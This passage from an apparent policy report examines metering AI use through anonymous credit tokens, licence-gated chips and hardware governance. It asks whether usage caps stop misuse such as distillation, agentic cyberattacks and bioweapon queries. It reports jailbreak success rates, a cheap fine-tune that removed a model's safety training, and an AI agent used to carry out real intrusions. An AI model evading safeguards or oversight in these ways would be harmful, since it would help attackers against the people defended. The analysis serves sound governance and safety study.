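When Alice asks her next question, she reveals a serial number that the server has never seen. Nothing in the credential connects this question to her purchase or her first question.

If she saves a copy of the original credential and tries to spend it again, the server finds the serial number on its list and refuses. She can't reset that list because it is on the owner's machine. She also can't spend 11 credits from a balance of 10. Her proof has to show that the remaining balance can be written as a row of binary digits, as 5 can be written as 0101, and this is impossible for a balance of −1.

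The credential takes up 192 bytes. The message that spends it takes up

32 × (14 + 4L) bytes

where L is the number of binary digits allowed for the balance. Four digits are enough for ten credits, which makes 960 bytes. The server also has to store 32 bytes for every serial number, or 32 GB for a billion requests.

Cloudflare timed several schemes. The table compares the work needed to let a user make 1,000 requests. The first row is the time for one blind signature multiplied by 1,000.

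| Scheme | Server's time to issue 1,000 uses | Server's time to check one use | Message that spends one use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Pass, blind signatures | 2.7 seconds | 0.04 milliseconds | 300 bytes |
| Privacy Pass, keyed functions | 0.1 seconds | 0.06 milliseconds | 96 bytes |
| Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) | 1.3 milliseconds | 0.74 milliseconds | 288 bytes |
| Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) | 0.25 milliseconds | 1.8 milliseconds | 1,867 bytes |

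With ACT, the user's device also needs about 1.7 milliseconds to prepare each payment and 0.5 milliseconds to accept the change. These times are negligible next to the seconds a language model may take to answer, so computing time is not a serious obstacle to anonymous metering.

ARC and ACT suit different services. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Yun et al., 2026) is the draft standard for ARC and succeeds attempts such as the IETF's *Rate-Limited Token Issuance Protocol* (2022). With ARC, a user can make many requests at once, but the issuer can't cancel a credential early. With ACT, the user has to wait for the server to return their remaining balance before making another request. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Meunier, 2026), which names AI models as a possible use, presents this wait as an advantage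 because people who share a credential can't use it simultaneously and the server can end a session by refusing to return the balance. However, if the connection drops before the balance arrives, an honest user may lose it.

ACT's protection against forged credits depends on a mathematical problem being hard, so a large enough quantum computer might let people forge them. Its privacy doesn't depend on any such problem, so even that computer couldn't reveal who had spent old credits. ACT does leave some clues to a user's identity visible, including their network address, the time of each request and the amount spent.

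### A deposit instead of an account

Crapis and Buterin, in *ZK API Usage Credits*, proposed a related system in February 2026. The customer locks a deposit in a program on a public blockchain and then sends requests anonymously. One of their examples is a deposit of 100 digital dollars that pays for 500 questions to a language model. With each request, the customer proves that

(i + 1) × C ≤ D + R

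where i is the number of earlier requests, C is the most that one request can cost, D is the deposit and R is the total refunded so far. With a deposit of 10 credits and a maximum cost of 2, the customer can make five requests if each costs the full amount. If each turns out to cost 1, the refunds stretch the deposit to nine requests, with one credit left over.

Crapis and Buterin's scheme punishes double spending as well as preventing it. Each request reveals one point on a straight line, and the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis is the customer's secret key. One point is consistent with any key, but a customer who uses the same request number for two different questions reveals two points, which are enough to draw the line. If the points are (2, 11) and (4, 17), the slope is 3, so the line crosses the axis at 11 − 2 × 3 = 5, and the key is 5. The real system does the same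 calculation with enormous numbers. Anyone who works out the key can take the customer's deposit.

Customers also put up a second deposit, which the provider can destroy if they break its rules, for example by asking for help to build a weapon. The provider can't keep the money, so it has no financial reason to accuse people falsely. The public can see how often the provider destroys deposits, along with any evidence it posts, while the customer remains anonymous. A rich enough customer might still be willing to lose the deposit to break the rules.

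The proposal is still rough. Crapis and Buterin give no proof times, and a developer who built a demonstration left out the anonymous penalties because they would have made it slower and more complicated. A reader found that one version sent the server a value linking each request to the previous one, and Crapis and Buterin then changed it. Another reply to *ZK API Usage Credits* points out that the deposit is public, so observers may learn that somebody uses a private AI service before that person sends any requests. The wording of the prompts could also reveal who the customer is.

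### Checking the provider's meter

The customer has to trust the provider's count. In Crapis and Buterin's system, a provider could exaggerate the cost of an answer and refund too little, and the customer couldn't dispute it without giving up their anonymity. ACT has a similar gap, because the server proves that it signed the change correctly but not that it charged the right amount. A former Hugging Face engineer suggested fixed prices instead. The customer would choose a maximum answer length, such as 512 or 1,024 tokens, and pay for all of it. The provider would then have nothing to misreport, but an estimated 20% to 40% of the cost would be wasted. None of this shows that the provider ran the promised model rather than a cheaper one. Attestation could identify both the model and the metering program if the provider ran them in an enclave, but the service would be somewhat slower and the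 customer would have to trust the hardware. A mathematical proof of the whole computation would avoid relying on the hardware, but it would have to cover billions of multiplications for every token, while a payment proof covers only a balance and a signature.

### Harm that shows only across many requests

Anonymous credits can stop a customer from using a model too much, but they make it harder for the owner to notice what the customer is using it for. Someone planning an attack on a company might spread the work over 400 questions, each of which a security team could plausibly ask. The owner can see that all 400 came from the same customer if they were asked through an ordinary account, but not if they were asked using unlinkable credits.

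Both laboratories treat such patterns as a problem. Anthropic says it keeps data for 30 days because some misuse becomes detectable only across many requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) mentions people who repeatedly probe a model's safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as routine research.

A provider can't ban a customer it can't recognise when they return. The IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026) acknowledges that controls which depend on knowing the abuser's identity are incompatible with anonymous access.

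Cloudflare proposes a partial remedy that keeps the customer anonymous, using the balance in ACT as a crude record of past behaviour. The server might deduct 1 credit for an ordinary request and 5 for a suspicious one, so a customer with 10 credits could make only two suspicious requests, and the server would never have to link them. But this works only if each request looks suspicious by itself, and the server would treat each of the 400 plausible questions as ordinary. A customer who can easily get another credential can also start again with a full balance.

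The laboratories have chosen a different compromise, in which the owner knows who the customer is but its staff don't read the requests. In August 2026 OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans seemed to be diverging, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported, but they have since become quite similar.

OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, stores a customer's requests on the customer's own infrastructure or encrypts them with keys the customer controls. Automated software looks for patterns across the requests. If it finds one, OpenAI learns only the type of activity and how serious it is, while the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI already requires this system for GPT-6 Cyber customers who don't want OpenAI to retain their data.

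Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that can also keep the stored data in the customer's cloud account. Software reviews a rolling window of requests for signs of stolen login details and cyber or biological weapons work. It sends warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate them. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, including large banks, and planned to introduce it in stages from autumn 2026.

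That should work well when a thief has stolen a bank's login details or an employee is misusing the bank's account, because the bank wants to know. It is less reassuring if the customer is responsible for the misuse, since the people who receive the warning may be the ones who caused it. OpenAI's version at least sends OpenAI a signal it can act on, though its staff would have to judge the case without seeing the requests unless the customer chose to share them. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists appeals and incidents among the problems such systems still have to solve.

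## Chips that stop without a licence: designs and expert assessments

Offline licensing would meter use on the holder's accelerator instead of the owner's server. The chip works until it has used up a fixed allowance, then stops until the holder gives it a new signed licence. It doesn't need a permanent connection, because a licence is a small file that can arrive by email or on a storage device.

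Researchers at two American think tanks, the Center for a New American Security and RAND, proposed the idea in 2024 to help enforce export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and a smuggled chip would be worth little if it soon stopped working. In most designs, the party that issues the licences (the licensor) is therefore a government regulator, not the model's owner.

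### A licence in the firmware

Petrie (2024) worked out the simplest version in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*. The design needs only new firmware, the low-level software that a chip loads when it starts. The regulator signs each licence, which contains one chip's identity, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 2 billion cycles a second would use up in just under six days.

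The chip then does the following:

1. When it starts, it looks in its permanent memory for a licence.
2. It checks the signature, the chip's identity, and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
3. It records the number and adds the allowance to its meter.
4. It lowers the meter as it runs. At zero it stops and looks for another licence.

Step 2 prevents the holder from using a licence twice, but only if the memory cannot be rolled back to an earlier state. Petrie suggests recording used licences in fuses that the chip can blow but never repair, since some chips already track their firmware version this way. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuses. If it had 100 and each licence used one, each licence would have to last about 18 days for the chip to work for five years.

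The meter loses any unspent allowance when the power goes off. This is inconvenient for an honest holder but safe for the licensor, because nobody can gain cycles by restarting.

Petrie considers two security features essential. The chip must reject firmware that is unsigned or out of date, and it needs permanent memory that the holder can't easily alter (or it must request a fresh licence at every start). Nvidia's public documentation suggests that the H100 has both features, but doesn't specify how much of that memory is free. Attestation, duplicate meters and tamper detection would also help.

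Petrie estimated that a proof of concept might take three months and that existing chips might support the scheme within a year. The paper also lists serious weaknesses:

- Physical attacks could defeat it. Petrie's hope is that they would be too expensive and unreliable to repeat on thousands of chips.
- Tampering with the meter is hard to rule out. The chip could compare several meters and cancel the remaining allowance if they disagreed.
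- Holders could save up licences and keep running after the regulator stopped issuing them. The regulator could demand signed evidence that a chip had used its old licences before supplying more.
- Anyone who obtained the regulator's private key could issue unlimited licences, and a leak of the manufacturer's firmware key would be just as damaging.
- One flawed firmware release could leave chips that never install the correction open to abuse indefinitely.

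### Thousands of locks in one chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into each new accelerator, to avoid relying on a few components. Each block does a simple job that the chip needs, such as sending data left or right according to the first digit of its address. If a block's allowance runs out, it stops doing that job.

Each block needs its own licences:

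1. At power-up the block's allowance is zero. The block generates a 128-bit random number.
2. The holder sends this number to the licensor.
3. The licensor signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and raises its allowance by a set amount.
5. Each operation lowers the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops.

Suppose a block receives an allowance of 1,000 operations and has used 400 when the holder switches off the chip. When the power returns, the allowance is zero, and the old licence cannot restore it because the block now has a different random number. The chip therefore resists rollback without permanent memory, but the holder needs new licences after every restart.

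A repeated random number would let someone reuse an old licence, but this is extremely unlikely. If a million chips each had 10,000 blocks, and every block received two licences a day for five years, there would be about 36 trillion old licences. The chance that a new number matched the number in any of them would be about 1 in 10^25.

The manufacturer builds the licensor's public key permanently into the circuit, and the licensor keeps the private key. In the main design, the chip therefore contains no secret to steal, unlike the enclaves whose attestation keys researchers extracted in 2025.

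The block stops by default because a holder could easily avoid an "off" signal by disconnecting the chip or shielding it from radio signals.

Most of each block is the circuit that checks signatures, which takes about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, Petrie rounds this up to 40,000 transistors. The total is

40,000 × 10,000 blocks = 400 million transistors

or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

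Attackers normally need to find only one weakness, but with thousands of blocks they would have to get past nearly every one without damaging the chip, since even a few stopped blocks would spoil its results. If a method had a 99% chance of working on each block, and the attempts were independent, the chance of it working on all 10,000 would be below 1 in 10^43.

The attempts wouldn't be independent if every block had the same design flaw, so Petrie recommends mixing several designs. One design uses no cryptography. It stores 10,000 secret bits that the licensor also knows, and each licence must contain 50 of them, chosen at random. About 100 licences would reveal at most half of the secret bits, so a forger would typically know 25 of the 50 and have to guess the rest. Trying all 2^25 (about 34 million) possibilities at one guess a second would take about a year.

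The main threat Petrie considers is a secret project with a budget of around $1 billion to unlock 10,000 or more chips. A more ambitious goal is to withstand a government that has the chips and attacks them openly. These numbers make sense for preventing the training of a leading model. They are less reassuring for inference, because Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for running Kimi K3, and an attack too laborious to repeat on 10,000 chips might still be worthwhile on 64.

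Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, doubts that 40,000 transistors per block would be enough once designers add protection against induced errors and information leaks. Leaks matter mainly for the alternative blocks that hold secrets, because checking a signature requires only the public key. Even if every block needed five times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would use only 2.5% of an H100's total. The size of the blocks seems a smaller obstacle than fitting thousands of them into a chip without slowing it down or introducing faults.

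Petrie acknowledges that hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and that faulty blocks could stop legitimate work. The random numbers also have to leave the data centre, which may worry operators who keep their machines disconnected to prevent leaks. Petrie estimates that these numbers take up about 10 kB. With 10,000 blocks they would take up 160 kB per chip, which is still small but harder for a suspicious operator to inspect.

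### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

An off-switch enforces only one rule. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe a system, flexHEG for short, that could enforce many and change them later. It adds two things to an accelerator:

- A guarantee processor sits between the accelerator and everything else. It can examine the data and instructions going in and out, and block work that breaks the rules.
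- A sealed enclosure protects both chips. If someone opens it, the system erases its secret keys and can also disable the accelerator permanently.

The rules would be in updatable firmware. Depending on the configuration, the chip's owner might set them, or changing them might require signatures from several governments. The processor could also require an update at set intervals, for example every three months, and stop the accelerator if none arrived.

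Petrie and colleagues suggest rules for both training and inference:

| Possible rule | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| A maximum number of operations for training one model | Training |
| A maximum amount of training data | Training |
| Regular tests, with a halt if the model becomes too capable | Training |
| Approval by several governments for a very large training run | Training |
| A model may run only on named devices | Inference |
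| A model may run only with its safeguards in place | Inference |
| The chip needs an unexpired licence | Either |
| The chip may work only in permitted places | Either |
| Only a small group of chips may work together | Either |

The two inference rules make up what they call controlled deployment, in which the holder could use a model privately but couldn't extract it or remove its safeguards. The owner of a hospital's diagnostic model would want something very close to this. The list doesn't include a maximum number of runs, though a processor that can run any program and monitor all the traffic could presumably count them.

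Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain that an enclosure that reveals tampering is enough to support a claim about what a chip has done. An inspector who finds a broken seal stops trusting the chip's records. A promise about future use needs an enclosure that disables the chip when someone tampers with it, because otherwise the holder could break the seal and keep using the chip.

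Disabling chips automatically is risky for honest holders. If each chip had one false alarm every ten years, a data centre with 10,000 chips would have nearly three a day. The enclosure must let out hundreds of watts of heat and may need its own power supply, even during shipping.

The plans have become less ambitious. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo, proposed that chips check their own compliance, with no need for chip registries or inspectors. It predicted convincing prototypes by the end of 2025, given a concerted effort. By April 2025, Petrie and colleagues thought this version was probably infeasible, partly because a chip cannot detect malicious intent. They expected early versions to need occasional physical inspections. A year later, Ansari described the wider project as still at an early design stage.

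Petrie and Aarne hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres planned for the rest of the decade. But they estimated that adding the system to all leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips without it would remain useful for developing leading models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Those older chips would therefore remain useful for this purpose until 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers start work. Equipment added to existing accelerators, or new firmware, would be quicker to deploy but easier to defeat.

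### How experts rate the designs

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports on an August 2024 workshop for specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. It gives no numerical ratings, and it is not entirely independent, because Petrie was a co-author and Kulp had led RAND's original proposal.

They still found a lot missing. Accelerators already count operations and data transfers, but those counters are meant for debugging and users can reset them. Most research on tamper protection concerns small, low-power devices such as smart cards. O'Gara and colleagues called research on licensing AI chips "nascent", and considered mechanisms that need major changes to accelerators less promising because they could take years to reach production. This is a drawback of the embedded off-switch, the more secure of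 Petrie's two designs.

There is one commercial precedent, Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip they already have. It shows that a manufacturer can sell hardware with licensed features, but Intel's customers have much less to gain from breaking the lock than a government cut off from AI chips would.

Ansari's taxonomy covers 20 mechanisms and rates them on a four-point scale. "Requires R&D", the third level, means that a mechanism is plausible but has no working prototype. These are some of the ratings:

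| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies refusing service to a customer | Currently deployable |
| Physical inspection of data centres | Currently deployable |
| Finding a chip's location with software | Near-term |
| Counting operations securely on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG | Requires R&D |
| Requiring several parties to sign before training starts | Speculative |

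The mechanisms an international treaty would need most, including secure counting and off-switches, are among the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and widespread use another four years. The ratings come from one researcher's reading of other people's papers, who took the more cautious view where the papers disagreed. They reflect how little anyone has built and published, but a chipmaker may have done work it hasn't published.

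Ansari also compares three ways to build a meter. Petrie's blocks provide redundancy but are spread across the chip and have no sealed boundary. A guarantee processor is easier to seal, but it is a single point of failure. It would also handle all the accelerator's traffic, and nobody has published how much that would slow the accelerator. Adapting the existing counters would cost least but offer the weakest protection. Ansari suggests using the adapted counters for cooperative domestic companies and guarantee processors for international agreements.

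### The Chip Security Act

The proposed US law closest to these designs, the Chip Security Act, concerns where chips are rather than how much they are used. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported.

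The committee's text would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that helps show whether anyone has illegally diverted them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a definition broad enough to include software, hardware and periodic visits by auditors, but objects that visits are of little use unless unannounced. The government would have up to a year to impose the requirement, compared with 180 days in the May 2025 version that Legis1 describes.

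The quoted text doesn't call for a meter or an operating licence. A manufacturer might comply by having the chip reply to messages from servers in known places. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within a millisecond must be within 150 kilometres of the server. Dorsey (2026) says in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated this kind of check on H100s. There has been no comparable public demonstration of licensing.

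Reports conflict on whether the chip industry considers location checks feasible. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia didn't confirm this.

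In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that the bill was likely to be included in the Senate's annual defence bill. Negotiations were still going on in mid-November, and Rehman expected the final text in December.

### A limit on the chip, not the model

Offline licensing limits the use of a machine. Petrie's firmware counts clock cycles, which roughly measure how long the chip has been on, so its licence resembles a time limit. The embedded blocks count operations, so they come closer to limiting computation.

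Neither count corresponds to a fixed number of answers. Each token takes roughly one multiplication per weight, so an allowance of 8 × 10^18 multiplications would cover about a billion tokens from a model with 8 billion weights, but only 100 million from one ten times as large. A hospital that bought such an allowance for its diagnostic model could also use it to run a chatbot or a weather simulation, or to train a new model.

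A chip licence also does little for a model's owner unless something else ties the model to licensed chips. Petrie mentions licences for particular weights or approved workloads, but only as future work.

Monitoring can reveal a little about the kind of work a chip is doing. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested it on users who try to disguise their work, and recognising training does not reveal its purpose. Petrie and colleagues note that a chip also could not detect whether someone searching for security flaws intends to repair or exploit them.

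Most of these proposals focus on training, which needs huge numbers of chips in one place. Ansari found no comprehensive plan for governing the computation used for inference, even though models can now become more capable by using more computation when they answer. Petrie and colleagues say that their system could effectively govern only the most computation-intensive AI, because determined people will always find some unrestricted chips. However, they think it might control even widespread use of a leading model if that model never left approved devices.

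### Objections and the designers' replies

A licensor that can switch off other people's computers could abuse that power to favour its own companies, punish a political opponent or put pressure on another country. O'Gara and colleagues recall the Clipper chip, a 1990s design by the US National Security Agency that would have let government agencies listen to encrypted calls. It never came into wide use, partly because people objected to this built-in access.

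Petrie and colleagues would require several governments to sign rule changes or licences. They also suggest a "baseline ruleset" that would always allow small or approved computations, even without a licence. A hospital could then keep running an approved model during a political dispute. But the baseline guarantee works only if it's difficult to change, so a loophole in it would also be difficult to close. Ansari notes that nobody has designed the governments' shared authority in detail, and expects many countries to reject remote control of their chips however good the engineering is.

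An honest holder could also lose access by accident. If the network failed or the licensor lost its keys, working chips would stop. Petrie proposes backup keys in several places, licences that last for days, and satellite links or couriers for emergencies. Longer licences make the system more reliable, but a chip with a week's allowance can keep running for a week after the licensor decides to stop it. They also don't help after a power cut, which resets the allowance in every embedded block to zero. If a storm cut both the power and the network, a hospital could be left without working accelerators even once it had electricity again.

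Protecting the signing key involves a similar compromise. If several organisations must sign each licence, a thief needs more than one key, but any organisation whose signature is essential can stop the chips by not signing. Using different keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage from a theft.

Designs that require new hardware do not cover chips already sold. Petrie's firmware could be installed on some of these, and governments could make the update a condition of buying more chips, or manufacturers could require it for warranties. For the rest, the designers rely on newer chips making up a growing share of total computing power. Petrie cites an estimate that the computing power of Nvidia's installed chips doubles every ten months. At that rate, today's chips would provide only about a sixteenth of the total in 40 months. This argument is stronger for training than for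 inference, since an accelerator too old to help train a leading model may still be able to run one.

Restrictions on one company's chips might also push customers towards its rivals. Ansari points out that the approach depends on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, and that China is investing heavily to stop relying on them. Ansari also cites a model in which export controls that are too strict speed up the restricted country's own chip development.

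Petrie and colleagues accept that a country able to make chips could gradually leave any agreement by making unrestricted ones. In their model, an agreement could last if others detected cheating quickly enough to keep the cheat's chance of winning the AI race at or below 75%. The participants would also have to see at least a 10% risk of catastrophe in developing AI without coordination, and not value winning far above the existing balance of power. These conditions might deter a government from building a secret data centre, but they wouldn't deter a customer who already had a copy of a model and needed only a few dozen unrestricted chips to run it.

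## Does limiting use prevent misuse?

Even a limit that nobody can break prevents harm only if the harm takes more uses than the limit allows. Someone who needs one dangerous answer can get it under almost any limit. A limit can hinder a company that needs ten million answers, but the company may get around it by opening more accounts. The owner can't set the limit very low, because honest customers need to use the model too. The limit also no longer prevents misuse once anyone can download another model that does the same job.

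### When a few answers are enough

A cap on the number of runs doesn't prevent misuse that needs only a few. The usual worry is biological weapons. Someone planning one might ask a model a few dozen questions, about as many as a student preparing for an exam. A licence for ten thousand runs would cover those questions hundreds of times over.

It is less clear that a lack of answers is what holds such a person back. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. Presumably laboratory work depends a good deal on practice that written advice can't replace.

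That result may not hold for today's models, which are much stronger. A trial of this size could also miss a modest effect, and results from novices don't reliably predict how much a model would help a trained biologist who is missing one detail. But the case for limiting the number of answers is weak whatever later trials find. A limit prevents no misuse if the answers don't help, and it doesn't stop someone who needs only a few helpful ones.

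### When an attack takes a long run

Some cyberattacks use far more of the model by having it work as an agent, which carries out a long task by itself, running programs and reading the results. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, describes a Chinese-backed group that used Claude this way. The agents carried out 80–90% of each operation, and people intervened at only four to six decision points per intrusion. A limit on the number of conversations would hardly have affected the group, but a limit on tokens might have.

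Tests give an idea of how many tokens an attack can take. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from summer 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) let models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. That is enough for 100,000 ordinary questions and answers, assuming 1,000 tokens for each exchange.

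An attempt of that length is cheap, though.

| Model | Weights | Cost of 100 million tokens in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | Closed | About $85 |
| GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai | Open | About $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open | $1.19 |

Anthropic would have to cap each customer's spending below $85 to prevent even one full attempt. A cap that low would also cut off programmers who leave an agent working on a large but harmless job. A higher cap would still restrict someone who wanted to attack hundreds of companies at once.

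Real attacks may take more tokens than these, because AISI's networks had no defenders. Models have also improved. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, but by 1 December two newer models had solved the hardest test network AISI has built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

Long runs also give the owner a long record of requests to search for patterns. That record is probably more useful than the cap against this kind of misuse, but the owner doesn't get it if credits are anonymous or the model runs on the holder's own machine.

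### When the model itself is the target

Distillation requires more answers than any other misuse, so a limit should work best against it. The best public evidence comes from Anthropic, which in February 2026 accused three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude's abilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

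That is an average of roughly 700 exchanges per account. A limit of 1,000 would not have restricted the average account, and an honest customer could easily want more.

VPN Central's *Anthropic Exposes Chinese AI Labs' Claude Distillation Attacks with 16M+ Exchanges* breaks the total down by company. The last column shows how many ten-thousand-run licences, like the hospital's, would add up to each company's figure.

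| Company | Exchanges | Equivalent licences |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 15 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 340 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 1,300 |

Someone who wants one ability from a model needs far fewer answers than someone who wants the whole model. For an owner who relies on a cap, the smallest figure, DeepSeek's, is therefore the most worrying. Fifteen ordinary customers could have made as many exchanges between them. DeepSeek's exchanges concentrated on reasoning and on getting around censorship, while Moonshot's concentrated on using software tools and on computer vision.

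The number of exchanges is poor evidence of how much the three companies' models improved. Distillation is also a legitimate technique that laboratories use to make cheaper versions of their own models, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused. But if the campaigns worked even partly, answers from a metered model helped train models without usage limits, and two of the companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, publish model weights.

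VPN Central reports that Anthropic traced the copying campaigns through network addresses, payment patterns and details about individual researchers. Anthropic didn't catch them by counting requests, and the accounts mixed copying with ordinary use. Untraceable credits would have hidden the link between payments and requests, which matters especially here because each request in a copying campaign can be innocent on its own.

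### Split accounts and resold access

A per-account limit restricts a person only if that person can't get more accounts. If a job takes N answers and each account allows k, the job takes N/k accounts, so the limit adds the price of those accounts to the cost of the job. If identity checks raised the cost of a false account to $50, 24,000 of them would cost $1.2 million. That would deter a hobbyist but probably not a company that trains its own large models.

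Resellers open or obtain accounts and sell access to them, so customers don't have to get their own. VPN Central reports that such services resold access to Claude to get around the restrictions on China. The model's owner sees an account that stays within its limit but doesn't know who is using it.

Criminals use resellers as well. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. It said the attackers' costs had fallen largely because attack software was widely available, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Open models and resellers are the two main ways around an owner's limit. Stricter identity checks could reduce resale, but they would not stop attackers from using open models.

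Limits enforced on the holder's side have a similar problem. A hospital can't share its server with a stranger as easily as it could share a password, but its staff could still enter the stranger's questions into the model. Some quantum sessions are designed so that a holder can sign them over to someone else, which would make resale easy.

Owners also learn little about misuse of other companies' models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic can see only misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid monitoring. A fall in detected misuse could therefore mean that the limits are working or that the most capable attackers have switched to other models.

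### What purpose filters have achieved

A counter can't distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones, so owners add filters that check the content. These filters have had some success on the owners' own servers. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked against Claude models with their safeguards in place.

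Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, so they were comparing their company's product with a competitor's, and the techniques they used were simple. Claude's safeguards have failed in practice, since the Chinese-backed group got Claude to carry out most of a series of real intrusions. A well-maintained filter on the owner's server probably stops casual misuse and makes determined misuse slower and riskier.

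Open models have much weaker protection. The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with possible harmful uses, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. AISI also found that safeguards barely interfered with its tests on open models.

Customers can sometimes remove a model's safeguards without having the weights, because some owners let them train a hosted model further on their own examples. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment in which further training on ten examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, compromised the safety training of a model on OpenAI's service. An owner who allows customers to train a model has to check the resulting model as well as the requests they send it.

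Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that for some models no filter that runs much faster than the model can catch every harmful prompt.

An enclave can keep a filter attached to the weights on a hospital's machine, but if the machine has no outside connection, the filter stays as it was when the model's owner approved it. The owner of a hosted model, by contrast, sees the attempts that get through and can improve the filter within days. People trying to defeat the offline filter can keep practising until they use up their allowance of runs, so a run limit complements the filter by restricting how often anyone can probe it.

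### How long before an open model can do the same

People don't need to evade a model's usage limits if a model without limits, such as an open-weight one, is good enough for their purpose. Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones range from about two to seven months.

Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on an index of general ability. On 3 December the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Fable 5.2, had a score of 368.

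In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was at the cybersecurity level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report the scores as 160 for GLM-5.3, 157 for GPT-5.4 from March, and 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Claude Mythos Preview, both from April. They warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

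Other measurements fall in between. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a lag of 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, on the day Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out | 64 days |
| Raschka | General ability, on 3 December | 93 days |
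| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Separate hacking skills, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | A complete simulated attack, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | Index of cybersecurity ability, in October | 6–7 months |

Raschka's figure of three months and Epoch AI's of six or seven differ partly because they were measured at different times. Epoch AI published before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November. The lag also grows by a day every day until another open model appears, which is how Raschka's figure rose from 64 to 93 days in a month. AISI measures from one release to the other, so its figures don't include this wait.

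The rest is probably a real difference between general ability and hacking. Epoch AI's two indexes gave a lag of four months for general ability and six to seven for hacking, and AISI's figure was higher for a complete attack than for separate skills. Open models seem to catch up more slowly on long chains of difficult steps. But AISI used fewer tests for complete attacks and treats that figure as weaker evidence. It also found that the lag in cybersecurity, which was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, had since shrunk.

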